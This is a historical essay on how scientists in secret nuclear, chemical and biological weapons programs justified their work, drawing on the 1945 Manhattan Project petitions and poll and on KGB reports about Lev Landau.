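# How Scientists in Secret State Weapons Programs Justified Their Participation

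## The secret programs and the records their scientists left

In the twentieth century, several governments ran secret programs to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Physicists, chemists, microbiologists, doctors and veterinarians did the central work, though most had trained for something else. Seven programs left enough of a record for historians to ask why these people took part: the American and Soviet atomic projects, the American and Soviet biological weapons programs, Iraq's nuclear and biological programs, and Project Coast, apartheid South Africa's chemical and biological program. The record is uneven, ranging from petitions some scientists wrote during the work to secretly recorded conversations and memoirs written forty years later.

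### What the treaties allowed

In the 1940s no treaty banned atomic bombs. The Geneva Protocol, which governments signed on June 17, 1925, after the gas warfare of the First World War, prohibited its members from using poison gas and germ weapons in war. According to *Geneva Protocol*, an overview by the American arms-control nonprofit NTI, the treaty did not restrict development or stockpiling and had no means of checking compliance, and so many members reserved a right to retaliate in kind that it amounted to a promise not to use the weapons first. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1928 on that reading and, as NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* recounts, pursued an offensive program because the treaty forbade only use. The United States signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until January 1975.

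The Biological Weapons Convention closed much of that gap. It opened for signature on April 10, 1972 and entered into force on March 26, 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a web page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), says that members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. The first article makes an exception for agents held for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous germ in order to make a vaccine against it, and the line between lawful and unlawful work can come down to quantity and intention. Superiors who told a scientist that the work was defensive were making a legal claim as well as a moral one. The Convention has no inspectorate, and only governments can lodge a complaint under it, with the UN Security Council, so it gave individual scientists no way to report forbidden orders.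 No general ban covered making chemical weapons until the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993.

### Seven programs

President Roosevelt approved the American atomic bomb in January 1942. In June the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District to build it, and in September Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took command, according to the National Park Service's chronology. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret personnel report and found that employment peaked at 125,310 in 1944, but that the project had made around 610,000 hires by the end of 1946 because people kept leaving. He estimates that about 485,000 people worked on it before the end of the war. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, accounted for a couple of thousand at most. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over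 on January 1, 1947. Los Alamos went on designing weapons, and a second weapons laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in 1952.

The American biological program was smaller and drew much less attention. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) dates its formal start to 1943, under the Army's Chemical Warfare Service. Its research center at Camp Detrick, Maryland, employed some 4,000 people. President Nixon ended the program on November 25, 1969, when he renounced all methods of biological warfare and limited the work to defensive measures such as immunization. The U.S. Department of State's history of the Biological Weapons Convention includes Roosevelt's wartime pledge that the country would use such weapons only if its enemies did so first. That pledge, rather than a ratified treaty, was the main public limit on the program throughout its existence.

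Stalin signed the first Soviet atomic decree on September 28, 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov became the project's scientific head. The project stayed small until the bombing of Hiroshima. Two weeks later, Stalin made it the state's highest priority and put Lavrentiy Beria, the longtime chief of the secret police, in charge. *David Holloway's Interview*, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's interview with the project's historian, cites official figures that put the workforce at more than 600,000 people in 1951. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, and only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made the bomb material. The first Soviet bomb exploded on August 29, 1949.

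Soviet work on biological weapons went back to the 1920s, but the program that most defectors describe began with a secret decree in 1971, while diplomats were still negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union joined as a founding member. A further decree in 1973 created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that made medical and veterinary products as cover for weapons research. The Ministry of Defense funded and supervised it. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, puts the whole program at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians, roughly 30,000 of them in Biopreparat. The Convention made all the offensive work illegal from March 1975, but it continued under the Russian Federation at least into the 1990s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons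 Program*.

Iraq had ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and so had promised not to build a bomb. After Israeli aircraft destroyed its Osirak reactor on June 7, 1981, Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment under the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar. The raid also pushed Iraqi leaders toward germ weapons. An earlier biological effort had faded in the 1970s, and Smithson dates the restart to 1983. A year later Rihab Taha, a microbiologist with a new British doctorate, took over the research team. From 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamal directed the program, which employed about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians. Iraq had signed the Biological Weapons Convention but did not ratify it until 1991. The Gulf War that year cut both programs short, and UN inspectors later forced Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons.

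South Africa's defence minister approved Project Coast in late 1981. Gould and Folb (2000), in *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program*, describe how the Defence Force ran it through Wouter Basson, a young military doctor, using front companies that looked private but depended on military contracts. One company did the chemical work and another the biological. South Africa had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in November 1975, so the biological work violated the convention from the start. Officials reported destroying the stocks in January 1993, and histories usually date the project's end to 1995.

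### From good wages to prison

These programs differed widely in how freely people joined them. Wellerstein's turnover figures are the clearest sign that most people in the American project could leave when they liked. Construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, left at an average rate of 20 percent a month, and three resigned for every one that managers fired. The reasons they gave were illness, another job or bad working conditions. Moral objection was not among them, probably because so few of the workers knew what the site was for. Many had come for the good pay. "I thought I was rich!" recalled Kattie Strickland, a janitor at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, in an account published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Young scientists at Los Alamos were under somewhat more pressure, because they needed draft deferments.

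Project Coast also relied heavily on money to recruit scientists. Adriaan Goosen, the first managing director of its biological laboratory, testified that a military salary would not have attracted top scientists and that a company could offer more. Iraq at first recruited its best graduates by offering foreign travel and further study. By the mid-1980s, loyalty to the ruling Ba'ath Party counted for more than grades, and Iraqis at every level feared torture or execution if they fell out of favor. Soviet biologists received good pay and access to special shops, but the KGB watched them constantly. Smithson writes that many of them had moral objections but felt they could not quit without extreme consequences.

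The Soviet atomic project involved almost every degree of coercion. Physicists could decline to join, and some did, though Holloway adds that explaining why in public would have been dangerous. Other scientists worked as prisoners in a *sharashka*, a closed laboratory that the security services ran as a jail. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky was serving ten years in a labor camp, and his health was failing, when an official who wanted his skills had him moved in 1947 to such a laboratory at Sungul in the Urals. A declassified report at the National Security Archive describes German prisoners of war whom the authorities sent there, more or less as prisoners, after they continually refused to work elsewhere. People in the Special Assignment Camps had even less freedom. These camps supplied the project with forced labor from among returning Soviet captives, according to The Moscow Times'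 *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*.

Duress, a threat serious enough to reduce or remove blame for taking part, is a plausible defense for the people at Sungul. Whether a well-paid Biopreparat director acted under duress is much harder to judge. The country a scientist worked for does not settle the question alone, because a volunteer and a convict could be working on the same bomb.

### Motives, justifications and rationalizations

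A motive is whatever moved someone to take part, such as salary, fear, curiosity, or hatred of Hitler. A justification is a reason the person gives, whether or not it moved them. A rationalization is a justification that someone adopts after making the choice, or to quiet a doubt about it. Historians can read justifications directly, but they have to infer motives, and the inference is often shaky.

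Dates can help show whether a justification came before or after a scientist's decision to take part. Holloway says that after Hiroshima, Soviet physicists felt the real responsibility lay with the Americans, who had built and used the bomb first. That thought could have motivated a physicist who joined in 1946, but Kurchatov was running the project by early 1943, so for him it can only have come later, though it may still have been sincere. Reasons can also change while conduct stays much the same. In *Scientists and War*, Crowley (2004) reports a talk by the historian Daniel Kevles and quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, writing in 1945 that he and his colleagues could see "no acceptable alternative to military use". In 1947 Oppenheimer said that physicists had "known sin", but he went on advising the government on nuclear weapons for years afterward.

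A handful of justifications turn up in country after country:

- The race argument: we must build the weapon because an enemy may build it first. American and refugee physicists thought this about Germany.
- The parity argument: our side must have the weapon because the other side already has it. This was open to Soviet physicists from August 1945.
- The deterrence argument: we build the weapon so that nobody will ever use it. Iraq's leaders wanted unconventional weapons to deter Israel, but also to use in a conflict if necessary, so a scientist who relied on this argument was relying on them.
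- The defensive-purpose claim: the work only protects against an enemy's weapon.
- The replaceability argument: if I refuse, someone else will do the work, so my refusal changes nothing. It needs no enemy at all, and would serve equally well for any weapon and any government.

The justifications a scientist could honestly offer depended on what the scientist knew. Groves imposed compartmentalization across the Manhattan Project, dividing the secret work so that each person knew only what their own task required. According to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*, most workers had no idea what they were working on. In the Soviet biological program, scientists learned the purpose in stages. Most recruits accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs and found it odd that the rules kept them from talking to the laboratory next door. Only those their superiors considered good enough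 were read in, meaning they were formally told the program's secret purpose after signing a secrecy undertaking. Smithson reports that one recruit threw up within minutes of being told.

These scientists had already taken the job when they learned what it involved, so any reason they found for taking it came afterward. That would make nearly all their justifications rationalizations, unless the choice that matters is whether they continued once they knew. Judging them on that later choice seems fairer, provided they could have stopped.

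### Kinds of evidence and how each can mislead

The records that survive depend a lot on how a program ended. Gould and Folb call the 1998 hearing on Project Coast, before South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the first of its kind anywhere. Iraq lost a war and had to let inspectors in. Russia declassified many records of the early atomic project after the Soviet collapse. But *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reported that Russia was still officially denying the biological program, although President Yeltsin had confirmed it to American officials twenty years before. Historians therefore know about the Soviet physicists partly from state papers, but about the Soviet biologists mostly from what those biologists have chosen to tell.

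Petitions, letters and program papers from the time are valuable because their writers did not yet know how things would turn out. But a scientist writing to a general or a minister picks reasons that the reader will accept. Some people also wrote to harm others. A secret police officer once told Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet bomb laboratory, that he received many letters about him but believed none of them.

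Police reports and transcripts from bugged rooms record people who were not speaking to historians. But the speakers may have been performing for one another or may have suspected a microphone, and someone else decided which remarks to write down. Transcripts can also be inconclusive. The British secretly recorded captured German physicists at Farm Hall, an English house, where they heard the news of Hiroshima. After decades with the transcripts, historians still disagree about whether Werner Heisenberg misjudged how much material a bomb needed, hid what he knew, or never tried very hard to find out.

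Hindsight, faulty memory, and the wish to leave a good name can all distort memoirs. Truman recalled Stalin saying at Potsdam, in July 1945, that he hoped the Americans would use their new weapon on Japan. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, standing nearby, heard only a thank-you, while Stalin's interpreter remembered a nod. Compartmentalization adds errors even to honest accounts. Kurchatov used results from espionage without naming the source, and colleagues admired his scientific intuition for decades before they learned that some of his insights had come from spies.

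Defectors and exiles depend on the country that takes them in, which gives them an incentive to make their knowledge sound important and their own part sound unwilling. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, is the best-known source on the Soviet program and much of its organization. The CIA and the US Defense Department concluded that he had exaggerated how much material the program could produce or did produce, though visits to one plant revealed astonishing capacity. Defectors are also only the people who left, but scientists who stayed in Russia have talked too, as Raymond Zilinskas, a historian of the program, points out. Smithson has interviewed more than a hundred Soviet bioweapons scientists.

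Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, and lawyers can confront them with documents. They tend to protect themselves and blame whoever is already accused. Niel Knobel, the surgeon general who managed Project Coast, testified that nobody had ever considered an offensive biological capability, yet one of Basson's papers listed offensive biological research among the project's aims. Knobel and others also said that only Basson knew the details. Gould and Folb could not tell whether this was true or meant to shield the people above Basson.

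Anthropologists and sociologists who do fieldwork around weapons laboratories see habits and small talk that nobody would put in a petition. But they depend on the goodwill of the people they study, they cannot see the secret work, and people generally explain themselves to them in the best light they can. Experiments on obedience and harm let a researcher change one condition at a time, which historians cannot do. But the subjects are usually volunteers who spend an hour or two on an invented task and then can go home.

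## What Manhattan Project scientists wrote and voted in 1945

The richest documents written during the work itself come from the American atomic project. In June and July 1945, scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge wrote reports, signed petitions and voted on how the United States should use the bomb. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, counted 168 different signers. None of them knew how the war would end, and nobody could be certain the bomb would work until the test in New Mexico on July 16.

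The writers were arguing about the use of the bomb, and none of them proposed to stop work. They gave their reasons for building it only in passing, usually to explain why they had been in such a hurry but now wanted to hold it back.

### The race against Germany

Refugees were the first to make the race argument. According to the U.S. Department of Energy (2010), the Hungarian physicists Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner felt in 1939 that it was their duty to warn Americans that German scientists might build an atomic bomb first and that Hitler would be quite willing to use it. Szilard drafted the warning letter that Albert Einstein sent to Roosevelt that year.

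Manhattan Project scientists reasoned that Germany could probably build a bomb, since German scientists had made the discoveries that started the field, and that its government would have no scruples about using one. If Germany attacked with atomic bombs, Szilard wrote in 1945, the only American defense might be to strike back in kind. This reasoning justified having a bomb to answer a German one, but not using one first or using one on Japan, which did not have the resources to build its own.

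The race had been one-sided for years. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, the German program never got past the laboratory stage and had foundered by mid-1942, around the time the Army took over the American project and before Groves was in charge of it. American officials had little reliable intelligence and learned the truth only late in the war, through a counterintelligence mission called Alsos. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes scientific intelligence as an entirely new field at the time. The refugees' fear was reasonable given what they knew. But an argument about what an enemy may be doing can last for years without evidence, because people attribute the lack of evidence to the enemy's secrecy.

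Fear of Germany was already fading in 1943 and 1944 as the German armies retreated, and Byers (2002) writes that many project scientists began to worry instead about a nuclear arms race after the war. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944. By his account in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, fear of Germany had been his only reason for working on the bomb. Almost everyone else stayed, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, so while that fear may well have brought them to the project, something else must have kept them there.

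### The Franck Report

On June 1 the Interim Committee, a group of officials and science administrators advising Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The next day Arthur Compton, who directed atomic research in Chicago at the Metallurgical Laboratory, a cover name, briefed his staff on the committee's findings. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the briefing set off a flurry of activity there. James Franck, a German refugee with a Nobel Prize in physics, chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard and Eugene Rabinowitch. Rabinowitch did most of the writing, and the committee finished the report on June 11.

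*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) started from the claim that the American monopoly could not last. British scientists already knew most of the basic facts, Russian physicists had understood them in 1940, and no country could corner the world's uranium. The report's guess was that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, which turned out to be about right for the Soviet Union. Having more bombs than a rival would not make the United States safe either, because the rival would be tempted to strike first at its crowded cities. The best protection, the report argued, was an international agreement to control the weapon. But a country that secretly built such a bomb and dropped it without warning would have trouble persuading others that it wanted the weapon abolished.

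The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. Afterward the United States might still use it on Japan if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. For readers who thought an agreement was hopeless, the committee argued that the United States should delay revealing the bomb, since its first use would start an arms race and five or six more years would let the country build a substantial stockpile. Under that plan, scientists would keep making bombs long after the defeat of the enemy whose threat had led them to start.

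The committee used the race argument to answer an obvious objection, that it was strange for the people who had started the project to balk at using the result. It replied that knowledge of German work on a bomb had been the "main motivation" for the American effort. This claim helped the committee in June 1945 because it made the members' position look consistent. But it also matches what Szilard was doing in 1939, so there is little reason to think the committee made it up after the fact.

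Nearly all the committee's reasons are strategic, and Kirstein calls the case for a demonstration tactical rather than ethical. That describes the text fairly, but it may not describe what the members themselves believed. Howard Gest, who was a young chemist at Oak Ridge and later researched the episode, cites the historian Alice Kimball Smith in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. She wrote that the members found the moral argument personally convincing. If so, they probably left it out because they were writing for the War Department.

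One sentence in the Franck Report came closer to a moral appeal. It expressed the committee's fear that early use of the bomb without warning might make other nations see the United States as "a nascent Germany". When Rabinowitch asked to publish the report in 1946, the Army's censors cut or altered several passages and took particular care to cover this sentence with ink and typed x's. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, later worked out most of it from an original copy. He is unsure only of the word "nascent", and he notes that the sentence had no bearing on security.

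### The Scientific Panel's answer

A Scientific Panel made up of Oppenheimer, Compton, Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi advised the Interim Committee. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, which Oppenheimer signed for the group on June 16, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported that scientists were divided. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration. Others wanted to save American lives by using the bomb at once, and thought that preventing war mattered more than getting rid of one weapon. The panel leaned toward immediate use and saw no acceptable alternative to military use, though it also advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb beforehand.

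By the middle of June, leading scientists had two justifications that did not depend on Germany: the bomb would shorten the war with Japan, and the shock of it might help to prevent the next war. The panel added a third when it ended its political and military advice by disclaiming any "special competence" in political, social and military problems. It did have the expertise to judge whether a demonstration could work, but on that question it wrote only that it could propose none "likely to bring an end to the war". Wellerstein (2012) writes in *Martian perspectives* that project scientists had spent enormous effort on making the bombs deadlier and none on how a demonstration might end the war without bloodshed. The panel's statement was probably honest, but nobody had done the work that might have changed it.

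### Szilard's petition and its seventy signers

Early in 1945 Szilard tried to see Roosevelt, with another letter from Einstein, to tell him that the original reason for building the bomb no longer applied. Roosevelt died on April 12, before they could meet. In July Szilard drafted a petition for his colleagues to sign. The first draft, dated July 3 and published as *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), described atomic bombs as "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked the president not to use them in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people at Chicago signed it.

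Szilard sent copies of the petition to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a covering letter (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). In it he wrote that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though they would have risked their lives or freedom by doing so. The project's scientists risked only the displeasure of the people in charge, so he thought they had less of an excuse. He doubted that the petition would change anything, but he thought it important for many scientists to be on record as objecting on moral grounds. Szilard therefore already had later readers in mind, which complicates the usual reason for trusting papers from the time over memoirs.

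A month before his petition, Leo Szilard had signed the Franck Report, which made much the same request on mostly strategic grounds. He told his colleagues that a short petition was not the place for arguments of expediency, because they needed a thorough analysis of the postwar situation. He probably believed both the strategic and the moral reasons and chose between them to suit the document.

Some colleagues objected to the wording of Szilard's July 3 draft, and he toned it down. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated July 17, has seventy signatures including his own, and omits the line about annihilating cities. The signers asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. In that case, they asked him to decide in light of the moral responsibilities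 involved. Kirstein argues that historians have wrongly treated the signers as opponents of the bombing, since both drafts allowed it under conditions. He is right about the final version. The July 3 draft mentions similar conditions in its body, but its closing request contains none beyond "the present phase of the war", so the drafts seem to differ more than he allows.

Wigner signed, and so did Walter Bartky, the laboratory's assistant director. Many of the others were junior chemists, junior physicists and research assistants.

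On July 19 Szilard gave the petition to Compton. The signed copy was in a sealed envelope that he wanted only the president's mail staff to open. Compton passed the papers to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, who forwarded them to Groves on July 25 with a letter claiming that, taken together, they generally supported the existing plans. Groves kept them until August 1 and then sent them to Stimson's office. The committee's secretary, R. Gordon Arneson, later recorded that they went no further because the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had had their say through the Scientific Panel, and the president was out of the country. The bomb fell on Hiroshima on August 6, and Truman never saw the petition. Gest eventually found the torn-open envelope in the National Archives.

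Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, but Groves had the Army reclassify it as secret. In a letter to Szilard, an officer guessed that Groves did not want readers to conclude there had been dissension in the project. The Army released the petition only in 1958. Officials also drew up lists that marked each signer "important" or "not important", often with the date the person left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition for the web, concludes that the officials meant to retaliate. Kirstein calls the lists intrusive but found no evidence of a purge.

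### Oak Ridge for and against

Scientists at Clinton Laboratories, the research site at Oak Ridge, wrote their own versions of the petition. Eighteen backed Szilard's first draft but replaced its last paragraph with a call for convincing warnings that a new weapon was coming. Another 67, including Gest, asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it without restriction, and to give Japan time to consider the consequences of refusing to surrender.

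George Parker, a chemist, and D. S. Ballantine petitioned against Szilard's position and accused him of endangering the project's security by circulating his own petition. They claimed to share the feelings of people with sons and daughters fighting in the Pacific, and they expected the bomb to become an "everyday implement of war", like other weapons before it. In a separate letter to Compton on July 16, Parker opposed any warning and looked forward to a victory that would help to "tame" Russia. His letter adapted the earlier race argument, with Russia now the reason to want the bomb.

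The petitions cannot show how many people supported or opposed the government's plans, or that dissenters outnumbered supporters by about eighty to one. People who were content with the plans had no reason to write to the president, and people who were uneasy had some reason not to.

### The Chicago poll

Compton asked Farrington Daniels, a senior member of his laboratory, to poll the scientists. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported that he took the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some people in their groups. Each voter put the number of the option closest to their own view in an envelope.

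| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
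| 4. Hold a public demonstration but make no military use of the bomb | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from these numbers. Nichols added the first two options together and wrote in his memoirs that 61 percent favored using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. In 1960 *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third and found that 72 percent wanted a demonstration before any combat use. Both sums are correct, but which conclusion is right depends on what the 69 people who chose the second option understood by a "military demonstration in Japan", and nobody asked them. Kirstein explains that the phrase could mean an attack on a military target with few civilians nearby, but that officials frequently used it as a euphemism for bombing a range of targets, including civilian ones.

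Of the 150 scientists who voted, only 19 ruled out military use. The other 131 chose options that allowed for full use of the bomb in the end, including 23 who would have let military effectiveness decide how to use it. The sharpest dispute was over whether Japan should first get a warning or a demonstration, and most voters disagreed with the Interim Committee on this.

The ballots probably reflect what ordinary project scientists thought better than the petitions do, because voters did not have to sign a paper that the Army would read. But the section chiefs chose whom to ask, Daniels left out the Argonne laboratory and the Patent Division, and about a third of the remaining academic staff did not vote. The date is also uncertain. Daniels gave it as Thursday, July 18, but July 18 was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's history blog, places the poll before the July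 16 test, and July 12 was a Thursday. If the blog is right, the scientists voted on how to use a bomb that had not yet been tested.

### Groves's rule and who could talk

Los Alamos had no poll and produced no petition, partly because of compartmentalization, which Groves called "the very heart of security". According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the project's leaders already wanted strict secrecy in early 1942, before Groves took charge, to keep Germany from speeding up its own program or sending spies and saboteurs, and to let the United States use the bomb with the greatest surprise. Groves thought that compartmentalization gave adequate security and made people "stick to their knitting", since the project did not exist to satisfy their curiosity. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the German part of the case for secrecy, as it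 did the race argument, but compartmentalization continued.

Managers split employees into small teams and forbade them to discuss one another's work. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other. They excluded weapons and schedules and named the few people who could exchange any information. Scientists complained mostly that these restrictions wasted time. Szilard told Congress that the bomb could have been ready eighteen months earlier without them. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, saying that the policy depressed him. Franck conceded after the war that the Army had needed to be strict, though at a "stiff price" in talent and time.

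The rule also kept the question of using the bomb among the few people with a need to know. Among the working scientists, only the four on the panel had been officially asked for advice. Chicago's scientists could not learn the timetable. Szilard guessed that a test was near when the Army suddenly banned telephone calls to Los Alamos. When Wigner took the petition to Oak Ridge, the Army stopped its circulation there and a colonel "bawled out" Wigner, according to the journalist Peter Wyden. Gest quotes Wyden's account but corrects its figures.

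The scientists at Los Alamos knew what they were making, so secrecy does not explain why they were so quiet about its use. Rotblat remembered evenings there when about twenty people debated what to do with Germany after the war and mostly avoided discussing the bomb. Chicago had largely finished its part, as Byers points out, so people there had time to think about what came next, while Los Alamos was racing to get the weapon ready. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, liked the idea of the petition but felt that the military had made up its mind long before, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

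Kirstein and Gest disagree about whether Oppenheimer blocked Szilard's petition. Kirstein writes that he did, because he did not think scientists should try to influence policy. Gest thinks Oppenheimer issued no ban and only persuaded Teller, to whom Szilard had written, not to circulate it.

In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), Teller explained why he worked on the bomb. "I worked because the problems interested me," he wrote, adding that duty alone could not have got him into it against his inclinations. He did not believe that agreements could outlaw any one weapon. The only hope, in his view, was to convince people that another war would be fatal, and for that "actual combat use might even be the best thing". He thought the accident of having worked out the bomb gave scientists no special right to a say in its use, and that their task was to get the secrecy lifted so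 that the public could decide.

None of this depends on a threat from Germany, although Teller had been one of the three Hungarians who raised the alarm in 1939. His curiosity may have been there all along, or he may have noticed it only once he no longer feared Germany. The letter does not show which. Teller also sent a copy to Oppenheimer, his director, with a note saying that he believed they agreed on the main points.

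Two transcriptions of Teller's 1945 letter to Szilard differ on what he would do if Szilard convinced him of the moral objections. In the Atomic Archive's version, Teller says he "should quit working", and in Wellerstein's he "should keep working". "Quit" makes better sense, since Teller had just said that duty could keep him out of such work. He also asked to hear from Szilard, Wigner and Franck "whether you think it is a crime to continue to work".

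## What was overheard: Landau in secret police reports and the German physicists at Farm Hall

The Chicago scientists chose their words for a general or a president. Lev Landau, the leading Soviet theoretical physicist, was talking with friends in his Moscow flat, and the ten German scientists whom the British held at Farm Hall in 1945 were talking with each other. Informers and hidden microphones picked up what they said.

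### Landau's work on the bomb

The Soviet secret police arrested Landau in April 1938 over a May Day leaflet that called on workers to save socialism from "the criminal Stalinist clique". They released him a year later, after his director, the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, promised in writing to keep him out of trouble. According to the historian Alexei Kojevnikov (Physics World, 2002), the authorities never withdrew the charges. Landau later received a Stalin Prize and a seat in the Academy of Sciences, but the police still classed him as a political criminal in their files.

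Kojevnikov thinks the leaflet was probably genuine. In *Без ретуши* ("Without Retouching"), Landau's student Boris Ioffe (2004) suspects that the police made it up, because Landau had moved to Moscow to escape arrest and was no martyr. Either way, Landau came out of prison believing that the Soviet Union was a fascist dictatorship. Ioffe once heard him say that two more months there would have killed him.

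In 1946 Landau headed the theorists at Laboratory No. 3, a Moscow institute that belonged to the atomic project, and he stayed on half-time afterward. In *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project*, Kiselev (2008) used the archive of the First Main Directorate, the agency that ran the project, and found that Landau had contributed a great deal to reactor theory and to the calculations behind the first Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs. According to Ioffe, in *Hans Bethe and the Global Energy Problems*, Landau's group also did early work on another hydrogen bomb design, which Ioffe's colleagues continued from 1951.

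### What the informers reported

In December 1957 the head of the Communist Party's department for research and higher education asked the KGB for a summary of its material on Landau. The KGB's seventeen-page reply, dated December 19, was based on reports from many agents and recordings from listening devices. An English translation appears as *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* in the Bukovsky Archive, an online collection of documents that the Soviet dissident Vladimir Bukovsky copied.

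According to the report, Landau was determined in 1952 to do as little as possible on an important assignment for the nuclear weapons ministry. He said that a reasonable person should keep well away from practical work, but that any refusal had to be made "very carefully". In January 1953 he told a close friend that he would give up classified projects for pure science, in which he was falling behind, "if it were not for Clause 5", the ethnicity entry in his Soviet passport, which listed him as Jewish. He added that classified work gave him some influence. He denied working for the good of the motherland and did not care whether Soviet physics came first or tenth in the world. He said that the state had reduced him to "an educated slave" and that this determined everything.

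Landau had good reason to be afraid. That same month, *Pravda* accused a group of mostly Jewish doctors of plotting to murder Soviet leaders. According to Ioffe, the Party secretary at Landau's institute tried to replace Landau as head of theory during the antisemitic campaign, and failed only because Stalin died in March. But work in the atomic project protected some people. In *Landau's Theoretical Minimum, Landau's Seminar, ITEP in the Beginning of the 1950's*, Ioffe recalls being the only Jewish physics student at Moscow University to get a post in the city in 1949, at Laboratory No. 3. The university sent his Jewish classmates far away or left them without jobs.

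In late March 1955 the minister, Avraami Zavenyagin, called in Landau and another physicist, Vitaly Ginzburg, to discuss classified work. On the way Landau warned Ginzburg not to ask for him. Landau quickly persuaded the officials to leave him out and agreed only to talk about the subject now and then. Afterward he told an acquaintance, who was informing on him, that there would be no talks and that he would never do such work again. He gave up the weapons assignments but kept his half-time post at Laboratory No. 3, where he went every Wednesday for a seminar and long conversations about physics and politics, until a new rule against second jobs ended the post in 1958.

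These dates support what Landau told his friend. He gave his reason while he was still doing the work, and he stopped two years after Stalin's death, when the danger had eased. Joseph Rotblat had likewise left Los Alamos once his reason for being there was gone. The KGB had another explanation, that Landau wanted to travel abroad and secret work stood in his way. But the KGB wrote that this applied "especially in recent times", which fits 1957 better than 1955.

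### Protection as a reason

Landau took part because he needed protection from the state he was arming, and he could get it only by being useful. His reason had nothing to do with the weapon or any foreign enemy. The need to be useful limited how little he could do, which may explain why a man who wanted to do the minimum appears in Kiselev's archive as an important contributor, although much of that work came before 1952. The KGB wrote in its summary of him that he carried out his assignments "in good faith".

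Landau may also have played down his part. In May 1957 he told the visiting American physicist Victor Weisskopf that Igor Tamm had worked on the bomb calculations, and that he himself had too, but to a lesser extent.

It is hard to say whether this amounts to duress. The KGB report contains no specific threat against Landau for refusing. Kapitsa refused to work under Beria and lost his institute, but he was not killed. Landau, unlike Kapitsa, was Jewish and had political charges hanging over him, and he had already been imprisoned in Moscow. Fear probably excuses much of what he did, though less than it excuses what was done by the convicts and prisoners of war at Sungul, who were confined there.

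Landau joked that the survival of Soviet physics was the first example of successful nuclear deterrence, according to The Independent's *Obituary* of Yulii Khariton. Stalin left physics alone because he needed it, so the bomb protected Soviet physicists from their own leader rather than from a foreign enemy.

### How far to trust the file

The weapons remarks seem to come from informers rather than microphones. Most of the conversations with exact dates are from 1956 and 1957, and the report mentions a technical fault in one of those recordings. Informers work from memory and need to bring back something worth hearing. Much of the report is about whether Landau would defect if the authorities let him travel, so its compiler had reason to include hostile remarks. The comment about good faith goes against that aim, which makes it easier to believe.

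Landau was sometimes careful about what he said. In 1953 he mocked the leadership over Beria's fall, and later told a different agent that he had been wrong. But by late 1956 he was calling the country's rulers executioners in his own flat, so he either did not suspect microphones or had stopped caring whether he was overheard.

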